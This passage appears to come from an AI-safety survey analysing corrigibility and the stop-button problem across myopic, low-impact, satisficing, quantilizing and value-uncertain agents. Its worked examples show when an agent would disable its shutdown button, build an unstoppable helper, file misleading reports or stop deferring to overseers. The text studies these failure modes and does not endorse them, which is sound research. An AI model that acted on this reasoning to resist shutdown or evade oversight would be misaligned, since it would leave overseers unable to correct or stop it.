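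This follows from the purpose of the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues say that bad outcomes of the default course don't count as the agent's side effects, because the agent didn't cause them. An agent that tried to correct everything that went wrong would also take away the customer's sushi. With a starting-state baseline, the agent would prefer repair here if the button had worked at the start and λ were above 1, because silence would be worth 10 − 5λ and repair would be worth 5. But that baseline can make shutdown count as an impact.

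**Subagents.** AUP measures the agent's own abilities, so the agent can avoid the penalty by giving abilities to something else. Suppose it can give up 1 unit of reward to build a helper that will finish the task if someone stops the agent. The helper has no stop button and works only on the main task. Building it uses nothing that the auxiliary goal needs, so the agent's ability to pursue that goal stays the same and the penalty is 0. Building the helper is worth 9, compared with 5 for working normally, so the agent builds it however heavily the penalty is weighted. The overseers can then still stop the agent, but the helper will finish the task.

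A measure of the whole world, such as Armstrong and Levinstein's, could detect the helper's effects, but it doesn't limit what several low-impact systems do together. Armstrong and Levinstein use this in a design for deflecting an asteroid with a laser. One AI supplies the horizontal coordinate for aiming the laser and another supplies the vertical one. Each acts as if the other were switched off, so it expects the laser to miss and counts its own impact as low. Together they deflect the asteroid, as intended. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a series of low-impact AIs could also have a large impact that nobody intended. They suggest making each system indifferent to the others, but say that this patches one problem and that there is no proof there aren't more.

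## Mild optimization: theorems, arguments and counterexamples

Myopic and low-impact agents score their options in unusual ways, but they still pick the option with the highest score. Mild optimization leaves the scores unchanged and changes how the agent picks. In the stop-button example, disabling the button scores 9 and working normally scores 5, but a mildly optimizing agent might still work normally. Whether it does depends on which options it accepts and how it chooses among them.

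### What a threshold permits

A satisficer accepts any option whose expected value reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 4, it accepts both working normally and disabling the button. With a threshold of 6, it accepts only disabling the button, so it does what a maximizer would do. A low threshold therefore lets the agent leave the button alone but doesn't require it to.

The definition doesn't specify how the agent chooses between two acceptable options. If the agent picks at random, it disables the button half the time, or nine times out of ten if there are nine ways to disable the button and one way to work normally. Designers could tell the agent to prefer whichever acceptable option interferes least with its overseers, but then this extra rule would be protecting the button, and the rule would fail whenever the threshold was above 5.

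Some people use "satisficer" for a maximizer whose utility stops rising at a certain level. Capping utility can strengthen the reason to disable the button. Suppose the agent values any payoff above 4 as if it were 4. Working normally is worth 1/2 × 4 = 2. Disabling the button reduces the payoff to 9, which is still above the cap, so it is worth 4. Because the reduction doesn't change the agent's utility, the agent disables the button if there is any chance of a press. Without the cap, it would leave the button alone if that chance were below 10%.

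### Becoming a maximizer

A satisficer that can rewrite itself may not remain one. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, pointed out that becoming a maximizer is an easy way to reach a threshold. A maximizer can expect to do at least as well as a satisficer on a given utility function, except in special cases such as when others punish it for being a maximizer. So if a satisficer has a plan that reaches its threshold, it can also reach the threshold by becoming a maximizer and letting the maximizer carry out the plan. If the plan is complicated and rewriting itself is simple, becoming a maximizer is easier.

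The title is stronger than the argument supports. Readers objected that a satisficer gains nothing by becoming a maximizer if it already expects to reach its threshold. Armstrong replied that becoming a maximizer is also an acceptable action, so the satisficer has no reason to avoid it.

One reader described a case in which a satisficer has to rewrite itself to reach its threshold, which is 9 paperclips. It goes on a game show where it gets 8 paperclips if it loses a coin toss. If it wins, it can take 9, or turn them down and get 10. A satisficer would take the 9, so before the toss it expects only 8.5. It can raise that to 9 by rewriting itself as a maximizer, which would hold out for the 10. An agent that commits to a complete plan before the toss doesn't need to rewrite itself, but the only plan that reaches 9 is the one a maximizer would follow.

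Designers might try requiring the agent to keep its expected utility above the threshold after reaching it. Armstrong thought such an agent would then blind itself or turn itself off, because its expected utility can't fall if it receives no new information. An agent that blinded itself but kept running would also miss any request to stop.

### Targets and risk aversion

Another reader suggested an agent that accepts only results within a range, so that too many paperclips are as bad as too few. Such an agent would have no reason to become a maximizer, because a maximizer would overshoot the range. LessWrong's *Quantilization* page lists a later series by Jobst Heitzig on "aspiration-based designs", which give an agent a target to meet instead of a quantity to maximize.

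In the stop-button example, an agent that aims for an expected value between 4 and 6 would work normally. It would not disable the button and finish the task, because that plan is worth 9, which is above the range. But if the agent can disable the button and then do only enough of the task to earn 6, it accepts that plan, which is worth 5 after subtracting 1 for disabling the button. If the range applies to the actual result instead of the expected one, the agent prefers this plan to working normally, which yields either 10 or 0, both outside the range.

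Forethought, a research organization, has discussed making AI systems risk-averse, so that each extra unit of reward matters less to them than the last. A risk-averse agent is still a maximizer, but it may accept a certain reward instead of gambling on resistance. Suppose an attempt to disable the shutdown button works three times in four and otherwise leaves the agent with nothing. Overseers would have to offer a reward of at least 3.5 for accepting shutdown if the agent values every unit of reward equally. If the agent values a reward by its square root, about 1.8 is enough. When disabling the button always works, both agents need a reward of about 8, because resistance is no longer a gamble.

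### Why the power-seeking theorems cover satisficers

The results about "most" reward functions in the first section assumed a maximizer. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) proved that similar results hold for many other ways of making decisions.

One of their examples uses the video game Pac-Man. If the player goes left, a ghost kills it. If it goes right, it can get a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. A maximizer chooses death in the two cases where death is worth 10. A satisficer with a threshold of 3 picks at random between the outcomes worth 10 and 5. It always survives in the two cases where death is worth 0 and has an even chance of dying in the other four.

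Averaged over the six cases, the maximizer and the satisficer each die one time in three, as often as an agent that chose an outcome at random. In this example, satisficing changes which goals lead to death but not how often the agent dies across all of them.

The general theorem concerns a decision rule that takes a goal as its input. Let *A* be a small set of outcomes, such as shutdown, and *B* a larger set that requires staying on. Rearranging a goal means giving the same utilities to different outcomes. The rule is retargetable *n* times over, from *A* to *B*, if:

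- every goal that makes the agent favor *A* has *n* rearranged versions that make it favor *B*
- the rule can take all of these versions as inputs
- no version counts twice

Turner and Tadepalli proved that, under certain conditions, at least *n* times as many rearrangements of any given goal favor *B* as favor *A*. The proof matches each rearrangement that favors *A* with *n* that favor *B*, none of which is matched with any other.

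Satisficing, like any rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the options, meets these conditions if *B* contains *n* copies of *A* and swapping each copy with *A* leaves the full set of options unchanged. If an agent can end in one shutdown state or in any of ten other states, at least ten times as many rearrangements of its goal favor staying on as favor shutdown. "Most goals" here means most rearrangements of a goal, leaving out ties, rather than most of the goals that developers are likely to give an agent.

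The theorem also covers an agent that tries to *minimize* its utility, so it doesn't depend on the agent seeking high utility. It doesn't cover an agent that always shuts down whatever its goal, or one that can't find its other options. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, the learning algorithm DQN never got out of the first room, so no change of reward could redirect it to the other rooms. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will be more retargetable, because developers value methods that can teach an agent many tasks.

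### From most goals to trained systems

Thorstad argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that counting rearranged goals reveals little about what a trained system will do. He is criticizing an earlier theorem by Turner and colleagues, but Turner and Tadepalli count goals the same way. Thorstad considers a person who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values produces a robber, but it doesn't follow that this person could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder as options creates many more rearrangements that favor crime, without making the person any more likely to become a criminal.

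In a second objection, designers replace the single shutdown state with an imaginary "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most goals favor entering it, so designers could make agents safe just by offering it to them. If this seems absurd because an agent would value all of Dreamland's states about equally, then the number of states is not a good guide to what the agent would do.

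These objections show that the theorems shouldn't be used as forecasts. Satisficing still doesn't entail correctability, because the satisficer with a threshold of 6 is a counterexample.

A better approach may be to predict what a trained system will do in situations close to those in which people have tested it. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents*, proved two results of this kind. The first concerns agents that come close to maximizing a known reward. Suppose every policy within ε of the best possible reward reaches shutdown in fewer than *N* steps on average. Then, in a sufficiently similar environment, every policy within ε/2 of the best reaches shutdown in fewer than *N* + 1 steps on average, provided the policy doesn't "play dead".

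An agent plays dead by entering a state that closely resembles shutdown but that it can leave. An arbitrarily small change to the environment can add such a state, and the agent may then never shut down. Dreamland would be dangerous for the same reason if it had a hidden exit.

The second result covers fixed policies such as language models. It limits how fast the probability of shutdown can fall as the model's inputs move away from those in the tests.

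Both results concern a particular system and situations close to the tested ones, so they avoid Thorstad's objection about unlikely goals. But they apply only to a system that already shuts down, and the first also requires that every near-best policy shut down. That condition fails in the stop-button example, where the best policy disables the button. Gunter and colleagues also count an agent as safe if it shuts down eventually. They acknowledge that it might resist for a while first, or improperly influence the decision to shut it down.

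### Quantilizers

A satisficer accepts any option above its threshold, so it may choose a strange and harmful one as readily as an ordinary one. Taylor's quantilizer avoids this by ranking the actions in a trusted distribution, such as a human worker's, by expected utility and sampling only from the top fraction *q*. It imitates the worker when *q* = 1, and as *q* approaches 0 it picks the best action the worker might take.

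Let *D*(*a*) be the probability of action *a* under the trusted distribution and *Q*(*a*) its probability under the quantilizer. An action inside the best fraction has probability *D*(*a*)/*q*. An action on the boundary has at most that probability, and the rest have none. So for every action,

*Q*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*)/*q*.

Now let *c*(*a*) be the cost of an action to people, which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by *c*(*a*) and adding up over all actions gives

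E_*Q*[*c*] ≤ E_*D*[*c*]/*q*.

A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 therefore has at most ten times the expected harm of the trusted distribution. Designers don't need to know what the harms are, only that the trusted distribution keeps them low.

Suppose that a human worker disables the stop button 1% of the time, works normally 89% of the time and idles 10% of the time. Idling is worth 0. The best tenth of this distribution consists of all the disabling and some of the normal work:

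| | Trusted distribution | *q* = 0.5 | *q* = 0.1 | *q* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disables the button | 1% | 2% | 10% | 100% |
| Works normally | 89% | 98% | 90% | 0% |
| Idles | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Expected value | 4.54 | 5.08 | 5.40 | 9.00 |

The agent achieves most of the safe improvement by no longer idling. Below *q* = 0.5, the agent increases its expected value only by disabling the button more often.

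The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, explains how quantilizing may also prevent the agent from becoming a maximizer. Building a maximizer isn't necessarily a good way to quantilize, though it can be a good way to reach a threshold. If the trusted worker would hand the job to a maximizer once in 1,000 times, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 does so at most once in 100.

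Taylor also proved that no strategy has a better guarantee than quantilization if designers know only that the trusted distribution has a limited expected cost. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, showed that this guarantee is useful if the reward function leaves out only costs. If it might also leave out unlimited benefits, imitation is the only strategy with any guarantee, because a quantilizer may discard the actions that produced those benefits. In three simulated games, Carey's quantilizers outperformed agents trained to maximize a faulty score, but only one clearly outperformed imitation.

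Building a quantilizer is also difficult. Forethought's discussion of risk aversion describes training one as an open problem. *Explained simply quantilizers* suggests approximating one by sampling several actions from the trusted distribution and taking the best. With ten samples, the agent in the example disables the button if any sample does, which happens about 9.6% of the time.

### Repeated choices

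A quantilizer's risk grows with the number of choices it makes. Suppose it does ten separate jobs, each with its own stop button, and quantilizes each time with *q* = 0.1. If it has a 10% chance of disabling each button, the probability that it disables at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. For the trusted worker, with a 1% chance per button, the probability is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%.

The quantilizer's risk is even higher relative to the worker's if harm requires several steps. Suppose that escaping oversight takes ten particular actions in a row, and that the worker takes each with probability 1%, independently. The worker then escapes with probability 10⁻²⁰. If each action ranks in the best tenth, the quantilizer takes each with probability 10%, so it escapes with probability 10⁻¹⁰, which is still tiny but ten billion times higher.

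Ranking complete plans can help. If the agent ranked all possible plans for the ten jobs by total value and sampled one from the best tenth, the probability that it would disable at least one button would fall from 65% to about 39%. The original bound would also apply to the whole plan, so no outcome could become more than ten times as likely. Vanessa Kosoy's *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizers to choosing a complete policy and gives an efficient algorithm. The paper assumes that the unknown costs arise separately at different steps, so its method wouldn't cover a harm that results only from a combination of actions.

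### If the trusted distribution never obstructs

If *D*(*a*) is 0, *Q*(*a*) is 0 too, so a quantilizer never disables the button if the trusted distribution never does, however small *q* is and however much the agent would gain by disabling it. This follows logically, but the safety comes from the trusted distribution, and an agent that only imitated it would be just as safe. Quantilizing preserves this safety while making the agent more useful.

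It is hard to establish that a probability is exactly 0. If 1,000 recorded jobs contain no sabotage, the true rate could still be 0.3%, which would allow a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 to sabotage 3% of its jobs. Records of human work may also contain little relevant evidence, because human workers don't have stop buttons. Designers could collect examples of people operating a machine with a stop button, but these people wouldn't be deciding about their own shutdown.

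The theorem about retargetable agents doesn't settle how safe such a quantilizer is, because Turner and Tadepalli proved it for quantilizers that start from a uniform distribution, where every option is equally likely. Sabotage is then common if there are many ways to commit it. Quantilizers are given a human distribution instead because it makes sabotage rare even in that case.

### Penalties for leaving a reference policy

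Developers of language models use a related method. They start with a reference model trained to predict text and then train it to earn reward, subtracting a penalty for moving away from the reference. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the quantity that training maximizes as

E[*U*] − β Σ *P*(*a*) log(*P*(*a*)/*D*(*a*)),

where *U* is the reward, *P* is the new policy, *D* is the reference policy and β is the weight of the penalty. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is 0 when the policies are identical and infinite if the new policy ever does something that the reference never does.

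The best policy under this penalty gives each action a probability proportional to *D*(*a*)e^(*U*(*a*)/β). Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this as a belief update in which the reference model is the starting belief and the reward acts as evidence.

Like a quantilizer, this policy never disables the button if the reference never does. If the reference sometimes does, how often the policy disables it depends on the size of the reward. In the example with the human worker, an agent with a weight of β = 2 disables the button about 8% of the time. If the task were worth 100 instead of 10, the agent would disable it almost every time, whereas a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 would still do so only 10% of the time.

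Kwa and colleagues proved that penalizing divergence from the reference policy can fail when rewards are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extremely high rewards falls more slowly than exponentially. Suppose that an output with a reward of 1,000,000 has probability 10⁻¹⁸ under the reference policy. A policy that produces this output once in 100,000 times and otherwise copies the reference raises the average reward by about 10, with a divergence of only about 0.0003. With more extreme outputs, the average reward can rise without limit while the divergence approaches 0.

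An agent could behave almost exactly like the reference policy and still have a small chance of doing something extreme that earns a high reward. If that reward is a mistake, people gain nothing from it. A satisficer that chooses at random among acceptable actions has a similar problem. When the errors in its score are heavy-tailed and independent of the true value, raising its threshold eventually selects only for errors, and the results are no better on average than without optimization.

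The penalty works better when extreme errors are rare enough. If the errors are also independent of the true value, Kwa and colleagues proved that optimizing under the penalty can produce as much true value as desired, as long as that value has no upper limit. The reward models they tested appeared to have light tails, but they think the independence assumption is probably false in practice and future reward models may have heavier tails.

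A different problem arises when the reference policy only imitates people the designers trust. Suppose an imitator has watched people leave a stop button alone for years, but has never seen them in a power cut. It can't rule out that in a power cut they would do whatever earned the most reward. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) proved that an ideal imitator must give this possibility some weight. If describing the extra behavior takes 100 bits of computer code, the weight is at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰. An agent that waits for a power cut and then pursues near-maximal reward therefore diverges from the imitator by at most 100 bits over its whole lifetime.

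That limit doesn't depend on how much people's behavior the imitator has seen. More data make new situations rarer, but simple new situations keep occurring. Designers would have to keep the total divergence allowed over the agent's lifetime very small, which would also limit how much the agent could improve on the imitator. A single choice by a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 adds at most about 3.3 bits of divergence, so 31 such choices could add more than 100 bits.

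Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain instead of guessing what people would do. In theory this avoids the problem, but nobody can yet compute the ideal version. Their proposal also suggests a way to keep people involved in unfamiliar situations, when they are most likely to need to correct a system.

### The checklist

**Obedience.** Suppose the button only sends a request to stop, and ignoring the request is worth 10 while stopping is worth 0. A satisficer with any threshold above 0 and up to 10 ignores it. A quantilizer whose trusted distribution is how people act in the same position always stops when asked if they always do. If they stop 99% of the time, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 ignores one request in ten.

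**Vigilance.** In the earlier example, an honest report leads to a shutdown half the time and is worth 5, while a false report never leads to one and is worth 10. A satisficer with a threshold of 4 accepts either report, and one with a threshold of 6 accepts only the false one. Quantilizing protects people less well against misleading reports than against bizarre behavior, because humans write misleading reports too. If 5% of human reports hide a fault, up to half of a quantilizer's reports may do so at *q* = 0.1.

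**Caution.** A threshold on the agent's own reward places no limit on the damage that stopping it would do. A quantilizer limits this damage if designers know how much damage a shutdown would do under the trusted distribution. Suppose the world without the agent is worth 20 to people, and interrupting a trusted worker lowers this by 1 on average. Interrupting a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 lowers it by at most 10 on average, which is less than 20, so the quantilizer is cautious. At *q* = 0.01 the average loss could be as high as 100, so caution is no longer guaranteed.

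**Repair of safety measures.** If the button has already broken, saying nothing is worth 10 and repairing the button is worth 5. A satisficer with a threshold of 6 says nothing. Suppose trusted workers repair the button 90% of the time and say nothing the other 10%. The best tenth of their actions are then all silence, so a quantilizer that imitates them with *q* = 0.1 never repairs the button.

**Subagents.** A satisficer may build a maximizer to do its work, and the maximizer may keep going after the satisficer has reached its threshold. A quantilizer is unlikely to build one if trusted workers almost never would. But people often leave ordinary programs running by accident. If they do so in 2% of jobs, and those jobs score highest because the programs keep producing results, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 leaves a program running in 20% of its jobs. The quantilizer's bound limits how often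 this happens, but it doesn't limit what the programs do afterwards.

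## Uncertainty about what people want: theorems, arguments and counterexamples

Myopic, low-impact and mildly optimizing agents all treat the reward they are given as correct. In the stop-button example, the agent is sure that finishing the task is worth 10, so it expects a button press only to reduce its reward. An agent that is unsure what its overseers want can treat the same press as evidence that finishing would be a mistake, so it has a reason to keep the button working. The strength of that reason depends on how much the agent still has to learn about what its overseers want and how reliable it thinks they are.

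### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study a robot that is considering one action. The action is worth *U* to a human, and the robot wants to maximize *U* but has only a probability distribution over its value. It has three moves:

- act at once, bypassing the human, which yields *U*
- switch itself off, which yields 0
- propose the action and wait, which yields *U* if the human lets it go ahead and 0 if the human switches it off

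Suppose the human knows *U* and lets the robot act exactly when *U* is at least 0. Waiting then yields *U* when *U* is positive and 0 when it is negative. Whatever *U* turns out to be, this is at least as much as either acting or switching off would have yielded. Averaging over the robot's beliefs gives

E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0).

Waiting is strictly better than acting or switching off if the robot thinks *U* could be positive or negative, because waiting avoids the harmful cases and keeps the beneficial ones.

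*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through an example of Stuart Russell's. Rob, an AI assistant, is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice and thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, Alice approves 60% of the time, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. Now suppose Rob thinks the value lies between −10 and 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Rob still asks, but would not if the time or annoyance of being asked reduced the value to Alice by more than 0.5.

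The argument only works if the human's decision carries information about *U*. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast a human's press with a lightning strike, which is equally likely to switch the robot off whether the action is good or bad, so the robot gains nothing by leaving itself open to it. In the original stop-button example, the press came with probability 1/2 regardless of the task's value, so that agent also gained nothing by leaving itself open to the press.

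The game is a simple case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), which Hadfield-Menell, Russell and others introduced in 2016. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from observed behavior, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning finds behavior that earns a given reward. In CIRL, a human and a robot both try to maximize the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is, so the robot has to learn about it from what the human does.

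### An uncertain agent and the stop button

Suppose that finishing the task is worth either +10 or −10 to the overseers. They know which, and they mean to press the button only if it is −10, but they make the wrong choice with probability *e*. Disabling the button still costs 1. If the agent's probability that the task is worth +10 is *p*, waiting is worth

10*p*(1 − *e*) − 10(1 − *p*)*e* = 10*p* − 10*e*.

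Disabling the button and finishing is worth 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) − 1 = 20*p* − 11, and switching itself off is worth 0.

| Agent's confidence in +10 | Waiting | Disabling | Agent waits if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 − 10*e* | −1 | *e* is below 0.5 |
| 95% | 9.5 − 10*e* | 8 | *e* is below 0.15 |
| 99% | 9.9 − 10*e* | 8.8 | *e* is below 0.11 |
| 100% | 10 − 10*e* | 9 | *e* is below 0.1 |

At even odds, the agent's best alternative to waiting is to switch itself off. In the other rows, its best alternative is to disable the button, and it waits if *e* is below 1.1 − *p*. This threshold includes a 0.1 penalty for disabling the button. Without the penalty, the agent would wait if *e* were below 1 − *p*, which is its own chance of being wrong if it goes ahead. So, apart from the penalty, the agent defers when it thinks its overseers are less likely to be wrong than it is.

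*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result in a model where the human first communicates a preference. The robot never disables its switch if the human is fully rational, but if the human is partly rational, it leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants. That uncertainty may not be enough, as in the case of the agent with 95% confidence when *e* is above 0.15.

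People probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues represent this with a human who allows the action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*U*/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, found the exact limit for a robot whose beliefs about *U* follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The robot waits if

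|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β).

If the mean is 4 and the standard deviation is 6, the robot waits for a human with β up to 4.5. Halving the standard deviation lowers that limit to about 1.1.

Designers could get a robot to defer more by making it less certain than the evidence warrants, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this also makes it less useful. A robot that knows nothing about what people want has no basis for choosing which action to propose, and the loss of usefulness grows with the number of possible actions.

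### People who make mistakes

Sometimes an agent should refuse to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car has a clear idea of what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a human who gives a robot a series of orders, some of them mistaken. The robot uses all the orders so far to estimate what the human wants, then takes the action that looks best under that estimate. The paper proves that this robot does at least as well on average as one that follows every order, and that the two behave identically only if the human never makes a mistake. As the robot learns more, it comes to follow an order only when it is the best available choice.

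The same thing can happen with the stop button. Suppose the overseers make the wrong choice 12% of the time. At 95% confidence, the agent values waiting at 8.3 and disabling the button at 8, so it leaves the button alone. If further evidence raises its confidence to 99%, it values waiting at 8.7 and disabling the button at 8.8, so it disables the button, even though the overseers are as reliable as before. If the 99% is justified, disabling the button is also slightly better for the overseers on average.

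Milli and colleagues also simulated robots with an incomplete idea of what people care about. Suppose a robot plans journeys as if people cared only about time and cost, when they also care about noise. An order to take a slow, expensive, quiet route looks like a mistake, so the robot ignores it. Simulated robots that left out something people cared about obeyed too little, and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots that considered irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than one that always obeyed.

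They therefore recommend erring towards an overly complex model of human preferences. They also suggest a trial period in which the robot obeys every order and checks whether the orders fit its model. If they don't, the robot keeps obeying.

### Errors in the model

A programming error can be harder to detect than a missing feature. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey describes a game in which a safe action is worth 1 to the human and a risky action is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. The human knows which and gives the robot orders. In one robot out of ten, a programmer has written a plus sign instead of a minus, so the robot believes that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. This robot is still uncertain and can learn from orders which of its two cases it is in. But both values are above 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the human orders.

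The loss of 50 in 5% of games lowers the average result by 2.5. No game is worth more than 2, so the average is negative whatever orders the human gives. Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty robot ignores that too.

The off-switch theorem assumes that the robot's beliefs about *U* are sound, so it doesn't apply to this robot. More evidence can't correct the robot, because the truth isn't among the possibilities it considers.

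Carey then considers a robot with a separate mechanism that forces it to shut down on command. The human can order the safe action and shut the robot down if it disobeys, which gives an average of 0.9. But if the faulty robot can take a route that avoids the point where the command works, it does. Carey concludes that the shutdown mechanism should be small enough for developers to verify, and should work even if much of the rest of the system is wrong.

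A trial period like the one Milli and colleagues propose can miss such errors. Carey imagines a robot that can't distinguish shutting down from another action, so it counts all its predictions of the human's orders as correct. After the trial, it performs the wrong action every time.

### After the agent has learned all it can

Eliezer Yudkowsky's problem of fully updated deference arises even without a programming error. An uncertain agent may have reason to accept shutdown while people know something about its true goal that it doesn't. But as Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* explains, the agent may do better by observing people until it has learned what they know, after which it has no further reason to defer.

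Suppose the agent at the stop button thinks its task is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10, and its overseers err 20% of the time. Waiting for their decision is then worth 5 − 2 = 3. Suppose the agent could also disable the button, study its overseers until it knows the task's value, and finish only if that value is +10. This plan is worth 1/2 × 10 − 1 = 4, so the agent disables the button. It prefers this plan whenever the overseers' error rate is above 10%, the same limit as for an agent that was certain from the start. The agent's uncertainty no longer protects the button, because the agent can resolve it without waiting for the overseers' decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their game, in which the human's decision is the robot's only source of information.

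An agent can run out of useful evidence and still be badly wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the dispute with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favorite color and is unsure only about the color. If people said they didn't want the paperclips, the AI would learn nothing about the color, so it would have no reason to stop.

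Russell and his co-authors accept that an agent with the right values should sometimes not defer. *The Off-Switch Game* says that a robot that knows precisely what a person wants should take steps to prevent that person's mistakes. The paper with Milli says that the long-term aim should be robots that decide intelligently when to follow orders. On this view, an agent that stops deferring because it has learned people's values has succeeded, as the car has when it ignores the toddler.

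But an agent that has confidently learned the wrong values will reason the same way, and will also conclude from a press of the button that its overseers have made a mistake. An agent that consults its own model to decide whether to accept correction may refuse when that model is wrong, which is when people need to correct it. Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* argues that the agent's formula for learning its goal from its programmers may itself be wrong, and that adding this possibility to the formula as one more uncertainty would not solve the problem. The programmers therefore need to be able to correct the agent's behavior directly.

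This objection is persuasive as long as nobody can check independently that an agent has learned the right values. Milli and colleagues also conclude that, for now, designers should make robots err on the side of obedience. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues argue in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) that a machine that always obeys may be unsafe, but that its operators should sometimes overrule its refusals. To do that, they need a way of stopping the machine that doesn't depend on its agreement, and uncertainty about values doesn't provide one.

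### Private information

The off-switch theorem also assumes that the human knows what the action is worth. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In one of their examples, an AI has some code that may delete files a user no longer wants. The user knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and the AI knows whether the code is of an older or a newer type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

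| | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks first, a user with version 1.0 should refuse, because running the code would be worth −1 on average. A user with version 2.0 should approve, because running it would be worth 2 on average. Over all four cases, always asking is worth (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the AI instead runs older code without asking and asks only about newer code, the average is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. Under the best joint plan, the AI bypasses the user half the time, even though the user is perfectly rational and wants the same outcome as the AI.

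Garber and colleagues proved that if the AI's observations add nothing to the human's, some optimal plan has the AI always wait. If the human's observations add nothing to the AI's, some optimal plan has it never wait. The second result is close to the problem of fully updated deference, since an AI that knows everything its overseers know gains nothing by asking them.

Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the AI wait less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the AI always waits if the user knows only the first digit of the version number. If the user knows the full number, the AI runs one type of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. Better communication can have the same effect. When the AI can send only a few different messages, adding one more can change the best plan from always waiting to almost never waiting.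 But an AI that can tell the human everything it has observed loses nothing by always waiting.

These plans are optimal for the human in each game, so the AI doesn't make the human worse off by avoiding shutdown. But in some cases the human gives up the chance to stop the AI. For example, if the AI were wrong about which type of code it had, the user would have no chance to refuse.

### Misleading signals and attitudes to risk

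In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never makes an agent expect to do worse, provided that the agent maximizes expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs by the rules of probability. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their theorem with this result. Neth argues that an AI system may not meet Good's conditions, and that even one that does may not defer to the human if it might misread what the human wants.

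In the hotel example, suppose Rob might mishear Alice's answer with probability *m*. When the value lies between −10 and 90, asking is worth

(1 − *m*) × 0.9 × 45 + *m* × 0.1 × (−5) = 40.5 − 41*m*.

Booking without asking is worth 40, so Rob asks only if *m* is below about 1.2%. A similar doubt could apply to the system's own reasoning. Neth points out that updating beliefs exactly can require an impractical amount of computation, and that any physical system can malfunction. A sensible agent may therefore allow for some chance that it will draw the wrong conclusion from an answer.

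Some theories of rational choice also give extra weight to bad outcomes, and agents that follow them may avoid information because it could mislead them. To see how this could affect deference, suppose an agent starts from the worst outcome and multiplies each possible improvement by the square of its probability. At even odds, with overseers who err 20% of the time, waiting leads to −10 with probability 0.1, 0 with probability 0.5 and +10 with probability 0.4. The agent values waiting at

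−10 + 0.9² × 10 + 0.4² × 10 = −0.3,

so it switches itself off, whereas an agent that maximized expected utility would value waiting at 3 and wait. This agent's refusal to wait is safe but makes it less useful.

An agent's attitude to risk matters here only because its human overseers can be wrong. If they never err and waiting for their decision loses nothing, then waiting turns out at least as well as acting or switching off, however good or bad the action is. Even an agent with an extreme attitude to risk then has no reason to avoid waiting.

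### Several agents

Agents that would defer when alone may not defer when they compete. Agrawal and colleagues describe two countries whose AI systems both detect a threat to undersea cables. If both systems wait for human approval, the countries coordinate and each system gets a payoff of 6. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. If both act, they interfere with each other and each gets 3.

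If the other system is off, a system waits, because it gets 5 for waiting and 4 for acting. When both are running, there are two stable outcomes. Both wait if each expects the other to wait, and both act if each expects the other to act, since waiting would then bring 2 instead of 3. A system prefers to act if it thinks the other will act with probability above 2/3. Overseers could therefore test each system alone, see it defer every time, and still lose control of both in a crisis.

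Rivalry causes the failure in this example. Agrawal and colleagues also consider agents with the same payoff. If the payoffs are known and a perfectly rational human chooses among all the remaining combinations of actions, waiting is never worse for either agent.

### When uncertainty is enough

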